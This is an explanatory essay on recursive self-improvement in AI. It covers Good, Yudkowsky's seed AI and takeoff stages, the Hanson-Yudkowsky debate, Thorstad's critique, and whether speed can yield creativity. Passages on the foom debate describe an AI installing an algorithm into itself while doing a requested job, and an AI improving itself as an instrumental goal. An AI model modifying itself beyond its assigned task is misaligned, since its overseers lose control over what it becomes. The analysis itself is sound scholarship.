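# Recursive self-improvement: improving the ability to improve, and whether it could make a system more creative

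## What it means to improve the ability to improve

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system changes itself, and the changes it keeps make it better at producing further ones. The idea is studied mostly in artificial intelligence. AI systems are software and can learn to write software, so one might come to work on its own design. If this made it a better designer, the next round of work could go better than the last. Researchers disagree about whether such a process would speed up from round to round or gradually stop. They also disagree about whether it could make a system more creative, which roughly means able to reach ideas it could not have reached before, or would only help it reach the same ideas faster.

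Self-improvement was on the list of topics for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, the founding meeting of AI research, but attempts to build it failed consistently for the next half century (Hall, 2007, *Self-improving AI*). The best-known argument that it would matter comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and there would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind.

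Good's "unquestionably" is too strong for his premises. They give a machine that designs better than its makers do, but not a second machine whose lead over the first is as large as the first one's lead over people, since each improvement may be harder to find than the one before. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers named the missing premise the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems (quoted in Cunningham, 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Determining whether the thesis holds requires both measurement and the mathematics of growth.

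Good's argument starts from a machine that is already more intelligent than humans. A "seed AI" can start out weak, but it is designed from the outset to work on itself. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in September 1998 announced a half-finished document called *Coding a Transhuman AI*, with "The Art of Seed AIs" among its alternative titles. A year later, in a mailing-list argument, Yudkowsky claimed to have invented the term and described a seed AI as one that understands its own source code, can rewrite both the code and the architecture, and then uses the intelligence it has gained to redesign itself again. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky 2002, published in 2007) defines the term more formally as an AI designed to understand, modify and recursively improve itself.

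In the same paper, Yudkowsky warns that recursive self-improvement is "not a cheap way to achieve AI," because a seed AI must already have some intelligence before it can improve itself.

### Three kinds of change

A system that changes itself may come to do the same work faster or with less computation. It may make fewer mistakes or solve harder problems. It may also get better at changing itself.

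Suppose a program writes other programs on request. If a new version delivers the same programs in half the time, it is only faster. If its programs have fewer bugs, it is a better product. If someone gives it its own code and it finds useful changes that the old version would have missed, it is a better improver. An improver is whatever proposes changes and selects which ones to keep. For this program, becoming a better product and becoming a better improver overlap a good deal, because changing its own code is a programming job like any other. This is one reason programming ability matters so much to recursive self-improvement. But a program might become excellent at building websites without getting any better at revising the learning algorithm it runs on.

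Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, makes much the same distinctions. He counts solving the same problems faster or with less memory as improved efficiency, and groups lower error rates with it. He regards recursive self-improvement as fundamentally different because the system must also get "better at getting better". Adding hardware does not qualify, because a system that buys more memory runs better without getting better at improving itself. To meet the definition, it would have to engineer a faster type of memory.

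Yampolskiy also says that a truly recursive system would escape diminishing returns and that its improvements would grow more substantial with time. This condition is better left out because it builds the conclusion into the definition. A system could get better at improving itself in smaller and smaller steps until it levels off. It seems more useful to call that process recursive and to treat as a separate question whether the feedback runs away, meaning that each round of improvement arrives sooner, or is larger, than the one before.

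These distinctions now matter in practice because many research groups build language-model systems that revise parts of themselves. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, sort the changes such systems make by what each one alters. A task-local correction alters only the answer to the current task. A persistent change alters something the system keeps, such as the model's weights (the numbers that training sets), its stored instructions or its tools, so it also affects later tasks. A structural change alters the improver, and a fourth kind alters the standard by which the system judges success. Chen and colleagues caution against treating these kinds as a ladder with recursive self-improvement at the top, because keeping a change does not show that it helps later, and an improver that the system can edit is "not necessarily a more effective one". A loop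 whose improver never changes can also keep turning out better products, and many useful systems work this way.

Robotics researchers are similarly cautious. The review *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) grades evidence on four levels and ranks a revised improvement process that later rounds inherit one level below a verified gain in the improver. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) turns these levels into questions about a machine that learns from its failures. It asks whether the machine acts better, whether its new procedure teaches better, and whether the improved improver improves itself. Showing that the machine acts better does not settle the other two questions.

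### A compiler that compiles itself

A compiler is an example of a system that can improve itself and then stop improving. Compilers translate source code, the text programmers write, into machine code that a processor can run. An optimising compiler also rearranges the machine code so that it runs faster. Since a compiler is itself a program with source code, a programmer can use it to compile itself.

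Suppose a programmer uses a cruder tool to create the first working build of an optimising compiler. This build optimises the code it translates, but its own machine code is unoptimised, and it takes 100 seconds to compile its own source. The resulting second build is optimised and does the same job in 80 seconds. When the second build compiles that source again, it produces a third build identical to itself, and the fourth is identical too. Compiling itself therefore makes the compiler faster only once, by 20 seconds per run.

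| Build doing the compiling | Time to compile the compiler's source | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| First (unoptimised) | 100 seconds | The second build |
| Second | 80 seconds | An identical copy of the second build |
| Third | 80 seconds | Another identical copy |

A compiler's output depends on the source it is given and the optimisation rules it applies, and neither has changed. The second build applies the same rules as the first and merely finishes sooner. For a later build to beat it, the source would need a better rule, which in this example only the programmers can think of. The faster build helps them by cutting the wait to test each new idea from 100 seconds to 80.

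A program of this kind may keep improving after one pass. Yampolskiy describes a related case, in which a program that optimises source code for speed is run on its own source. He guesses that it might gain 20% on the first pass, 3% on the second, and nothing after a few more, though these figures are illustrative, not measured. A second pass could find further improvements if it starts from the rewritten code, where the first pass may have exposed a few. But the rules stay fixed, so the process stops once they have nothing left to change.

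Yudkowsky was thinking about compilers from the start. The contents list of the 1998 document includes "Self-swallowing compilers", and in 2002 he put the optimising compiler at the lowest of several stages of development. He wrote that it may make a great many improvements, but "they are not self-improvements, and they are not design improvements", since it adjusts the machine code without changing the program.

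### Improver and content base

Nothing accumulates in the compiler example. Some other processes build up a stock that makes its own growth easier, and these can run for a very long time and speed up even though whatever does the building stays the same. Yudkowsky describes them by dividing a process into an improver and a content base, which is the stock of material the improver acts on.

Yudkowsky's first case is the evolution of the human line, in which natural selection is the improver and the genes are the content base. The line's development has accelerated since it split off within the primate order. Yudkowsky attributes this to changes in the genes, not to any improvement in natural selection itself. Adaptations for language and intelligence brought new designs within reach and strengthened the selection pressure for more language and intelligence.

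In the second case, human culture, brains are the improver and knowledge is the content base. Knowledge has grown roughly exponentially because knowing things makes it easier to find out more. Changes in the brain have contributed little to this growth. By Yudkowsky's figures, modern humans have existed for 50,000 to 100,000 years, which is long enough for selection to shift some quantitative tendencies but not to build complex new mental machinery.

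He calls both processes weakly self-improving, meaning that a roughly constant improver adds to a stock whose elements help one another. In a strongly self-improving process, changes to the stock feed back into the improver's own intelligence, as they would in a seed AI that worked as intended. Progress can accelerate for millennia with no improvement in the improver, so acceleration alone is no evidence of strong self-improvement.

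Whether culture is an example depends on what counts as the improver, though. Writing, algebra and the controlled experiment are products of culture, and they have surely made people better at discovering things. The brain itself has stayed the same, but the brain together with its methods has improved enormously. The programmer Ben Goertzel came close to this point in a mailing-list exchange in February 2002, when he distinguished a kind of self-modification in which a mind's low-level learning mechanisms are fixed but its higher-level ways of learning are themselves learned. Yudkowsky replied that this was weak self-improvement, or ordinary learning, and that the strong kind began with changes to the underlying machinery. An entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, agrees with Yudkowsky. It grants that passing on knowledge is a form of self-improvement but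 denies that it is recursive, and predicts that with unchanged brains people would one day need more than a lifetime of learning to discover anything new.

That is a reasonable place to draw the line, but it is a choice. The same choice comes up with present-day AI systems, where a language model often stays fixed while the system rewrites the instructions and tools around it. This is weak self-improvement if the improver is only the model, but it may be the strong kind if the improver includes the instructions. People can disagree about this without harm as long as they state what they count as the improver and then check whether it has become better at making improvements.

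Strong self-improvement need not be explosive. Culture had a powerful improver from the beginning, whereas a seed AI would begin with a very weak one, so Yudkowsky does not infer from human history that the AI's growth would be at least exponential early on, or at most exponential later. When an AI improves one of its own components, it becomes part of that component's cause, and if it later gets smarter, it may be able to improve the component again. But this second gain may not be large enough to cause a third. An AI that has reworked only a few small parts of itself will get small secondary effects, and its human programmers will still account for most of the progress.

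### What counts as the "self"

After enough rewriting, little of the original program may be left, and Yampolskiy asks what "self" could then refer to. He suggests setting aside the question of identity and thinking of one system making a different system that serves the same goals better. AI companies now describe self-improvement in much the same way. Cunningham quotes Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, who in June 2026 defined recursive self-improvement as an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. They added that no such system existed yet.

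In the same month Clark set this "maximalist" version beside a "prosaic" one, a compounding speedup in the productivity of AI laboratories. In the prosaic version, the whole organisation improves, including its staff, AI systems, computers and working habits. Yampolskiy considered such mixed teams in 2015 and called their progress indirect, because he thought it was not really self-improvement while the human scientists remained unenhanced. That follows if the scientists are the improver, but not if the whole laboratory is. AI systems may take over part of the work of proposing and selecting changes, which can make the laboratory a better improver with the same people in it.

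The test for both a single program and a company of thousands is whether one cycle raises the capacity for the next. Suppose a laboratory trains one model and uses it to help build a second. The second model answers customers' questions better, which makes it a better product but has no bearing on the test. Suppose it also took eight months to build, while the first took twelve. If the first model did the work that saved those four months, then one cycle has raised the laboratory's capacity for the next, at least in speed. That is enough for Clark's prosaic version, provided the gains keep compounding. If the laboratory saved the time by buying twice as many chips, the gain came from outside the loop. In either case, the shorter build time doesn't show whether the laboratory can now find improvements that it would have missed before with the same people, chips and number of months.

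## The argument that a seed AI must get smarter and not only faster

A laboratory that builds a model in eight months instead of twelve may only be finding the same improvements sooner. In his 2002 paper, Yudkowsky argues that this matters because a system at any level of ability can find only some of the possible improvements to itself. Running faster lets it work through those sooner, but then it runs out. To keep improving, it has to become able to find improvements it could not find before, and he counts a change that makes this possible as a gain in "smartness" or "creativity". His argument is conceptual, since nobody had yet built such a system.

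### How one improvement can lead to another

Yudkowsky uses the term "self-encapsulation" for an AI becoming a partial cause of the components it improves. Suppose programmers write an AI's memory system and the AI then rewrites it. If the programmers later upgrade the AI's reasoning, the AI can return to the memory system and find a change it missed the first time. The better memory may then make the AI a better designer.

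How far self-improvement can go depends on how many layers of itself the AI can modify. In Yudkowsky's scheme, computational subsystems at the bottom produce cognitive talents, and talents combine with acquired expertise to produce competence in a field such as programming. People already use competence to gain expertise, since they learn more about programming by doing it. A seed AI could also use its programming competence to improve its underlying talents and subsystems. Each deeper layer takes more intelligence to improve, so a weak AI would gain little from this at first.

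He therefore expected a young AI to work on small parts of itself, using simple measures of success that the programmers supplied. It would have trouble understanding its own design for the same reason it would have trouble with any complicated system. But it might overtake people at programming before it matched them in general. He compared human programmers to blind painters because they have no sense organ for code, and thought an AI could have something like one.

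### Four stages of self-improvement

The argument so far gives no reason to prefer smartness to speed. The reason comes from Yudkowsky's four stages, which he calls epochs. They differ in what happens when the visible improvements run out.

At the lowest stage, the AI applies a limited set of fixed routines. Once these yield no more improvements, the AI has no other way to improve itself, like the compiler that compiles itself.

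The next stage is search, in which a program tries each available change, then each change that could follow it, and so on. More computing power can yield further improvements, but the power needed grows exponentially while the gains grow linearly. If ten edits are possible at every step, there are 1,000 sequences of three edits and 10,000 sequences of four, so a computer ten times as fast can search only one edit further in the same time. Yudkowsky adds that no amount of computing power widens the kinds of improvement such a program can find. If every available edit changes a numerical setting, a longer sequence of edits still only changes settings.

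At the third stage, the AI programs well enough to see many complex improvements at any moment, though each may be minor. It usually still has some left to make when the programmers next upgrade it, which lets it see new ones. Only the programmers' changes open up new regions of design space, the set of all possible designs, so if they stopped work, the AI would eventually run out of improvements. An observer could easily mistake this stage for recursive self-improvement, because the AI is always improving its own code.

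The AI reaches the fourth stage when its changes to itself sometimes make it smart or creative enough to see improvements it could not see before.

The same paper uses natural selection to explain what it means for a region of design space to be out of reach. Evolution can accumulate a thousand separate small improvements far more easily than it can find two changes that help together but do harm separately. Yudkowsky's example is the genetic code, which uses 64 three-letter "words" of DNA to specify only 20 amino acids and a stop signal. Reassigning a spare word to a new amino acid might be useful, but in a complex organism it would disrupt almost everything built on the old code unless a vast number of other changes came with it. Human programmers routinely plan coordinated changes of this sort, so they can reach designs that small independent steps are very unlikely to find.

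The first two stages describe programs that already existed in 2002, while the last two were projections. The fourth is defined by its result, and Yudkowsky does not specify what change to an AI's code would make it more creative or how to measure the gain. The stages are useful for describing a system, but they are not evidence that any system will reach the last one.

### The ladder and the dominoes

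An AI that reaches the fourth stage can still stop improving, because its changes only sometimes open new regions. Yudkowsky's "ladder question" is whether climbing one rung reveals enough opportunities to reach the next. Suppose an AI sees 30 improvements and makes them all, and the resulting gain in ability reveals ten more. Making those ten reveals two, and making those two reveals none. The AI then stops, even though it has improved its ability to improve.

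He also compares the process to a row of dominoes. A small push can topple the whole row, but how many fall depends on their arrangement. He concludes that people can judge the effect of a self-improvement only if they also count everything it triggers. But a wide gap after the fifth domino would leave the sixth standing, however easily the first five fell.

Yudkowsky calls progress open-ended if it can continue without human programmers. He said he had no idea at what point AI development would become open-ended, or how fast progress would be after that. Until then, people would have to supply most of the intelligence, so he warned that self-improvement is not an easy way to build AI.

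### Whose aim it is

The 2002 argument that a seed AI should aim to get smarter is advice to its builders, and the AI itself need not have that goal. If builders want self-improvement to continue, they should work on abilities that let the AI find new improvements, because faster code alone is not enough.

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether AI could suddenly race ahead of the rest of the world. In an example from 2008, Yudkowsky imagines someone asking a sophisticated AI for a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. The AI can treat this as an ordinary programming job, like writing a chess program. But its own memory happens to use the old algorithm, so it can install the new one in itself. The AI then improves itself, although it was only doing what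 someone asked.

In another post, he calls improving one's own capabilities an instrumental goal, meaning one that serves other goals. An AI trying to cure a disease might decide to improve itself first. But that goal gives it no general reason to prefer creativity to speed. If it already knows how to find the cure and lacks only time, it should make itself faster. Greater creativity is worth the effort only if it can't find the cure with its present abilities.

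### Chalmers's proportionality premise

Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that design capacity grows in proportion to intelligence, is in effect an answer to the ladder question. Suppose people build a machine that is 10% more intelligent than they are. According to the thesis, it is also a 10% better designer. If it can then build a machine 10% more intelligent than itself, the second machine is 21% above the human level, the third is 33% above, and the increases continue without limit.

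That example depends heavily on its "if". The thesis links intelligence to design capacity, but the argument also requires a link from design capacity to the intelligence of the next machine. More intelligent machines may be harder to design. The first machine might then design a successor only 5% more intelligent than itself, and that successor might achieve a gain of only 2.5%, with the gain continuing to halve each time. Every machine would improve on the last, but the series would level off about 21% above the human level, which is roughly what the proportionate series reaches after two machines.

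One could close the gap by defining design capacity as the intelligence of the best machine a designer can build. The second connection then holds by definition, but the thesis becomes a much bolder claim about how the difficulty of design changes as machines improve. The meaning of "10% more intelligent" is also unclear, because there is no agreed scale for measuring intelligence. The thesis also leaves open how long each generation takes. If each one took ten years, the proportionate series would grow by 10% a decade, too slowly to count as an explosion.

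### Flatline or explode

On 1 December 2008, Yudkowsky argued against such steady growth, claiming that when a process of improvement turns on itself, it "should either flatline or blow up". He thought moderate progress would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns, and compared this to flying through a very narrow keyhole. He had held a similar view since at least 1998, when he predicted in a mailing-list post that a seed AI would develop through "sharp snaps and bottlenecks", with slow improvement only where people intervened or added computing power.

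The 2008 argument uses k, which in nuclear physics is the average number of further neutrons that each neutron releases in a chain reaction. The reaction dies away at a k of 0.9994 and grows without limit at 1.0006. For self-improvement, k can stand for the average number of further improvements, of the same size, that each improvement triggers. If k is below 1, one improvement leads to 1/(1 − k) improvements in total, including itself, which is two if k is 0.5 and ten if k is 0.9. If k is above 1, the total has no limit. The keyhole is a k of exactly 1, the only value at which the process continues at a constant rate.

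But the keyhole between flatlining and exploding is narrow only if k stays fixed and nothing enters the loop from outside. Suppose k is 0.9 and human programmers contribute ten improvements a month. Each leads to ten in all, counting itself, so once the knock-on effects build up, the system gains 100 improvements every month. Any other k below 1 also gives steady progress, with a smaller or larger multiple. Yudkowsky's 1998 exception for human intervention allows for this case, and his 2002 stages describe it at length.

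A loop without people can also grow steadily. Yudkowsky himself gives the example of a bond. An investor who spends the interest receives the same amount every year, so total returns grow in a straight line. An investor who buys more bonds with the interest gets compound growth:

dy/dt = m · y

Here y is the amount invested, t is time and m is the interest rate. The output feeds back into the input, and the investment grows by the same percentage every year.

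Exact proportionality is not necessary either. Suppose a system's ability, y, improves at a yearly rate equal to the square root of y. Starting from 1, it reaches 36 after 10 years, 121 after 20 and 2,601 after 100. Each doubling takes longer than the one before, but growth never stops and ability never becomes infinite. The same holds if the rate is y raised to any other power between zero and one, so it is wrong to say that only one exact law of diminishing returns avoids both outcomes.

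Only Yudkowsky's claim about pace survives. He was describing how the process would look "from our perspective", and he doubted that its rate would resemble that of human progress. Smooth progress can be so slow that people see a standstill, or so fast that they see an explosion. Computers and brains run at very different speeds, so it would be a coincidence if an AI working entirely alone progressed at a human pace. The claim is much weaker for an AI that has to wait for people, or for experiments that take weeks to run.

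Yudkowsky also argues from evolutionary history that returns did not diminish in the past. Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it did to get from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. The human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, yet it is vastly more capable than a chimpanzee's. He reasons that if evolution, an unintelligent search, met no rising difficulty up to the human level, an intelligent search should not suddenly slow down just beyond it.

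He notes that the argument could fail if intelligent search has diminishing returns where blind evolution had none. This seems a serious possibility, because a good engineer tries the most promising ideas first and leaves the smaller gains for later, while mutations arise in no such order. Intelligent search could therefore start out faster than evolution and still slow down over time.

Yudkowsky returned to the keyhole a day later in *Hard Takeoff*. He had said that real development would contain too many jumps and bottlenecks for anyone to predict its path mathematically, and a commenter there asked how he could then know that a moderate path was unlikely. A defender could reply that we can predict that a pencil balanced on its tip will fall, even if we can't predict which way. But we can predict this only because we know the pencil is unstable, and the two sides disagree about whether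 self-improvement is unstable in this way.

### The bootstrap fallacy

A much older objection is that self-improvement always eventually stops. According to Hall, many researchers in AI and cognitive science dismiss the idea of a machine that improves itself without limit as the "bootstrap fallacy", because for decades learning programs, including Eurisko, made some progress and then stalled. Hall accepts that this is true of many machines but asks whether it must be true of every possible machine.

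One argument that a seed AI must get smarter, and not only faster, is that animals can learn only up to a ceiling. Chimpanzees would never create even a chimp-level AI, however long they worked on it. Another argument concerns inductive bias, the tendency of any learner to favour some patterns over others. A strong bias lets a learner learn quickly from a few examples but restricts what it can learn. On this argument, any learner fast enough to be useful has a limit on what it can learn.

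Hall answers with the example of the scientific community. Each scientist has a limited memory, a limited lifespan and fixed habits of thought. Science gets past these limits because when one way of seeing a problem fails, someone else eventually tries another. Hall sees no upper bound on what science can learn, so he concludes that unlimited learning is possible and that at least one example already exists. He argues that if people can build one machine with human-level intelligence, they can build many and have them work as a scientific community does.

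Hall's conclusion goes further than his evidence, since a process that has not yet met a limit may still have one. But if he is right, his answer weakens Yudkowsky's argument as well as the bootstrap objection. Science has continued for centuries with roughly the same brains, so a community of AI scientists might also keep making discoveries without any member becoming smarter. Hall even expects advanced machines to differ from people "quantitatively and not qualitatively", because people could in theory learn anything the machines learned.

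Intelligence still matters in his account, but only up to a threshold, which he suggests the average person may just miss. He asks whether a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 would just get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 would improve itself at an exponential rate. He also worries that a single mind, even a very fast one, could get stuck in its ways. This suggests that a thousand copies of one AI might make a poor scientific community, because they would all share the same biases. He expects any takeoff to be slower than others have imagined, because he thinks it first requires a community of machines at the level of research scientists.

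### Hanson's example of Engelbart

Hanson objected in the 2008 debate that economies have always improved the tools they use to improve tools. One kind of tool helps people make a second kind, which helps them make a third, which may help them improve the first. Groups of tools sometimes improve each other in a burst, but the bursts usually end quickly. By his count, only three in human history had a large and lasting effect on the growth rate of the world economy. He asked why anyone should expect more from an AI that improves itself.

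Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who is best known for inventing the mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at intellectual work, including the work of improving computers. He led a skilled team that built the tools he had in mind, and in 1968 they demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to about a thousand computer professionals. Yet the team never pulled far ahead of anyone. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the group dispersed. Hanson thought that even a glimpse of modern software would not have saved them, because good tools also depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

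Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools were "insufficiently recursive". They helped with the visible part of intellectual work, such as typing and moving text, but the hard part happens in the brain, which the tools could not change. Suppose Engelbart expected a word processor to make a writer 20% more productive but overestimated tenfold how much of the work was dealing with the typewriter. The real gain would be 2%. His team also relied on the outside world for nearly all its technology. If a group makes only 1% of the progress it uses, improving its own work by 50% speeds up its overall progress by only 0.5%. An AI that could do most of the improvement work itself would not lose its gains in this way.

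Both explanations fit what happened to Engelbart, so we can't use his case to choose between them. They differ over an AI that no longer needs outside engineers. Yudkowsky thought such an AI could pull ahead because it would contain the whole loop. Hanson thought it would still have to find all the small insights that a large community normally supplies. In another post in the collection, Hanson compared minds to cities. He argued that no grand theory lets a planner design a city that is suddenly far better than all the others, because a city works well when people get many details right, and he expected minds to improve gradually for the same reason. The dispute therefore depends partly on whether better minds come from a few deep ideas or from many details, and neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson had a self-improving AI to examine.

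Hanson also asked why only changes to a mind's architecture should count as "recursive", when many other innovations make further innovation easier. Yudkowsky answered that inventing science is different from rewriting one's own neural circuitry, and that people should recognise this difference before arguing about whether the two behave alike. Some later writers have used "recursive self-improvement" more broadly. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, applies the term even to cases in which people still do almost all the work.

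### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad asks what evidence there is that the feedback would be strong. He argues that the view that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person depends on assumptions about growth that lack adequate support. He finds that the leading philosophical defences of the view do not supply that support. His objection can succeed without proving that the feedback will fade, as long as it shows that nobody has given good reason to think it won't.

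One argument he criticizes comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and concerns "recalcitrance", or how hard a system is to improve. Bostrom suggests, based on hardware and software progress, that capability has been doubling about every 18 months. If the effort behind this was constant, a system twice as capable gained twice as much from the same effort, so it was half as hard to improve. Once such a system supplied the effort itself, effort would increase as difficulty fell, and capability would grow faster and faster.

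According to a summary of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, Thorstad replies that this confuses better hardware with greater intelligence. Hardware has improved enormously over the past 50 years, but each further improvement has brought a smaller gain in intelligence, which suggests that recalcitrance has been rising.

This is a good reply to Bostrom, but Yudkowsky could accept most of it. He describes diminishing returns from hardware at his second stage, where huge increases in computing power produce modest gains. These diminishing returns support his view that speed alone is not enough. But he would still need separate evidence that returns from better design do not also diminish. His evidence comes mainly from the evolution of the brain, which did not involve a system redesigning itself.

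Economists have found diminishing returns to research too. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* presents evidence that research productivity is falling sharply, which counts against forecasts of explosive growth. It also gives a reply from Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who argue that growth can still accelerate if the returns to producing ideas diminish slowly enough. The total amount of research may grow fast enough to make up for the lower yield of each unit. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* likewise models the outcome as depending on whether positive feedback is stronger than a force that works against it. Evidence of diminishing returns or of feedback is therefore not enough on its own to predict whether runaway growth will occur.

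## Whether enough speed amounts to greater creativity

Yudkowsky wants a seed AI to get smarter because he thinks speed alone would leave some improvements out of its reach. One could object that a computer trying every possibility must eventually find them all, so creativity depends only on how long we are willing to wait. The objection is partly right, but we need a definition of creativity to see which part.

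### Combining, exploring and transforming

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden developed an influential account of creativity. Her *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) treats creativity as an aspect of normal human intelligence and distinguishes three forms, all of which she thinks AI can model. *AI artificial imagination*, an IAI essay on the same three forms, defines creative ideas as new, surprising and valuable.

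Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as a poetic image or an analogy does. Exploratory creativity works within an established style of thinking, which Boden calls a conceptual space. A composer who writes an unexpected fugue is exploring, because the piece still obeys the rules of fugues. Transformational creativity changes the rules. Boden's paper *Creativity and artificial intelligence* describes the results as structures "which could not have arisen before". Mathematicians did this when they gave up Euclid's rule about parallel lines and arrived at geometries in which the angles of a triangle need not add up to 180 degrees.

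For a system that designs things, the conceptual space is the set of designs its rules can produce, so transforming it opens a new region of design space. This is close to what Yudkowsky means by creativity at the last of his four stages. But the words "could not" are hard to apply. *Precis of The creative mind* (Boden, 1994) says that such ideas are impossible with respect to a particular conceptual space, and it is often unclear which space a system is working in. A program that writes code in an ordinary programming language can already write anything the language can express, so on a strict reading it could never transform its space, however ingenious it became. If it looked for new rules, it would be searching a space of possible rules, which someone could fairly call exploration at a higher level.

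Boden claims that transforming a conceptual space yields the highest creativity. *The transformational creativity hypothesis* tries to make this precise enough to test by setting out what a conceptual space must contain and how an experiment might count against the claim. For self-improvement, a definition based on time and computing power is easier to apply. A system becomes more creative when it can find valuable ideas that it could not have found before with any realistic amount of either. A change to itself that achieves this is a creative self-enhancement. If the change only lets it do the same things with less time or computation, it is a speed-only self-optimisation. The limit of what is "realistic" is vague, but many cases are clearly on one side of it.

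### A search with ten operations

Suppose a program builds designs from ten basic operations and can tell whether a design works only once it is complete. If it tests 10¹² designs a day, it can try all 10¹² sequences of 12 operations in a day. (Trying all the shorter sequences too would take about 11% longer.) A computer a thousand times as fast could try all 10¹⁵ sequences of 15 operations in a day.

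Now suppose one 12-step solution consists of the same four-step pattern three times over. If the program adds this pattern as an eleventh operation, the solution is only three steps long. There are 11³, or 1,331, sequences of three steps, so the program finds the solution in about a ten-thousandth of a second.

The new operation makes solutions that don't use it slower to find. A 12-step solution that never uses the pattern is still 12 steps long, but the program now has eleven choices at every step, so it has to try up to 11¹² sequences, about 3.1 times as many as before.

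| Solution | Ten operations | Ten operations, 1,000 times faster | Eleven operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 basic steps, using the pattern three times | 1 day | 86 seconds | 0.0001 seconds |
| 12 basic steps, never using the pattern | 1 day | 86 seconds | 3.1 days |
| 20 basic steps, using the pattern three times | 270,000 years | 270 years | 7 hours |
| 44 basic steps, using the pattern 11 times | 3 × 10²⁹ years | 3 × 10²⁶ years | 7 hours |

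*Time needed to try every sequence of the required length.*

The faster computer cuts every search by the same factor, while the eleventh operation cuts some searches enormously and makes others slower. To match the eleventh operation without naming the pattern, a computer would need a speed-up that multiplies by about 909 each time the pattern occurs in the solution. It would have to be 750 million times as fast for three occurrences and 3.5 × 10³² times as fast for 11. No fixed speed-up is enough, because a solution with more occurrences would always require a bigger one.

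By the definition above, the program has become more creative at problems where the pattern recurs. Yet every design it finds is a sequence of the original ten operations, so the old program would have reached it eventually. The objection is therefore right about what a search can reach in principle, but it leaves out how long the search takes, which can be longer than the age of the universe.

The program also has to find which pattern to name. There are only 10,000 four-step patterns, and it could try each as the eleventh operation, searching three steps deep each time. That would take about 13 million tests, or roughly a second. But it would do this only if someone had programmed it to look for short repeated patterns, or if it had learned to. The original program just lists sequences of basic operations, and running it faster would not change that.

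The program can't avoid choosing which patterns to name by naming them all. With 10,010 operations, there are slightly more than 10¹² sequences of three, so it would gain nothing. The benefit comes from naming a few patterns that turn out to be useful, which can then build on each other. If a twelfth operation stands for three uses of the eleventh, the longest solution the program can find in a day grows from 44 basic steps to 132. But each name also widens the search, and with a thirteenth operation the program could no longer try every sequence of 11 operations in a day.

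### Running the same mind faster

A search program that tries every possibility will eventually find any solution. Minds don't work through every possible thought, so it is less clear what they would gain from more time. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) uses "weak superhumanity" for a mind like a person's that thinks faster, and "strong superhumanity" for one that has more than speed. To suggest how different they are, he asks whether a dog whose brain worked enormously faster would gain "any human insight", even after a thousand years of such a life.

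He leaves it as a question, but he clearly expects the answer to be no. A plausible reason is that a dog would spend the thousand years on the things that interest dogs. If nothing in the way it learns leads towards algebra, more of the same learning won't either. Speed only makes a system do sooner what it would have done anyway. Vinge thinks human minds have a similar problem, since a mind that never grew would, after a few thousand years, resemble "a repeating tape loop".

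But people, unlike dogs, have invented methods that changed how they think. Bostrom's example of a fast mind is an emulation, a detailed computer simulation of a particular human brain. *From HLAI to Superintelligence* quotes his estimate that an emulation running a million times faster than a brain could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. That work might include inventions as important as algebra or calculus, so a mind whose only initial advantage was speed could develop better ways of thinking within a day.

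Bostrom distinguishes speed superintelligence, which does what a human mind does but faster, from collective superintelligence, which is made up of many smaller minds, and quality superintelligence. Pablo and Leo, in *Quality superintelligence*, define the last as at least as fast as a typical human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent". According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter, the three kinds are good at different tasks, but each could eventually lead to the others, so indirectly they can all accomplish the same things. This seems right for a fast mind that can do AI research, but it doesn't hold for the dog, which would never start building a better mind.

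Even human minds might create little with the extra time. The physicist David Deutsch argues in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) that early humans already had the capacity to create new explanations, because they could not have learned language or complicated skills without it. Yet they made almost no progress for hundreds of thousands of years, which he blames on cultures that taught children to conform and suppressed anything new. His explanation is speculative, but the long lack of progress is itself a problem for the assumption that a thousand years of human-level thought must produce great discoveries. An emulation with the wrong habits could think very quickly and still repeat the same ideas.

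A fast mind may also run short of information. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Hutter (2012) distinguishes a speed explosion, a rapid increase in computing resources, from an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in intelligence far beyond the human level. Hutter imagines a virtual world full of intelligent programs. If extra computing power speeds up the programs and their surroundings equally, the only change the programs notice is that the outside world seems to slow down. If it speeds up only one program, that program has more time to think between observations and should make better decisions, though there may be a limit to how much it can work out from the same few facts.

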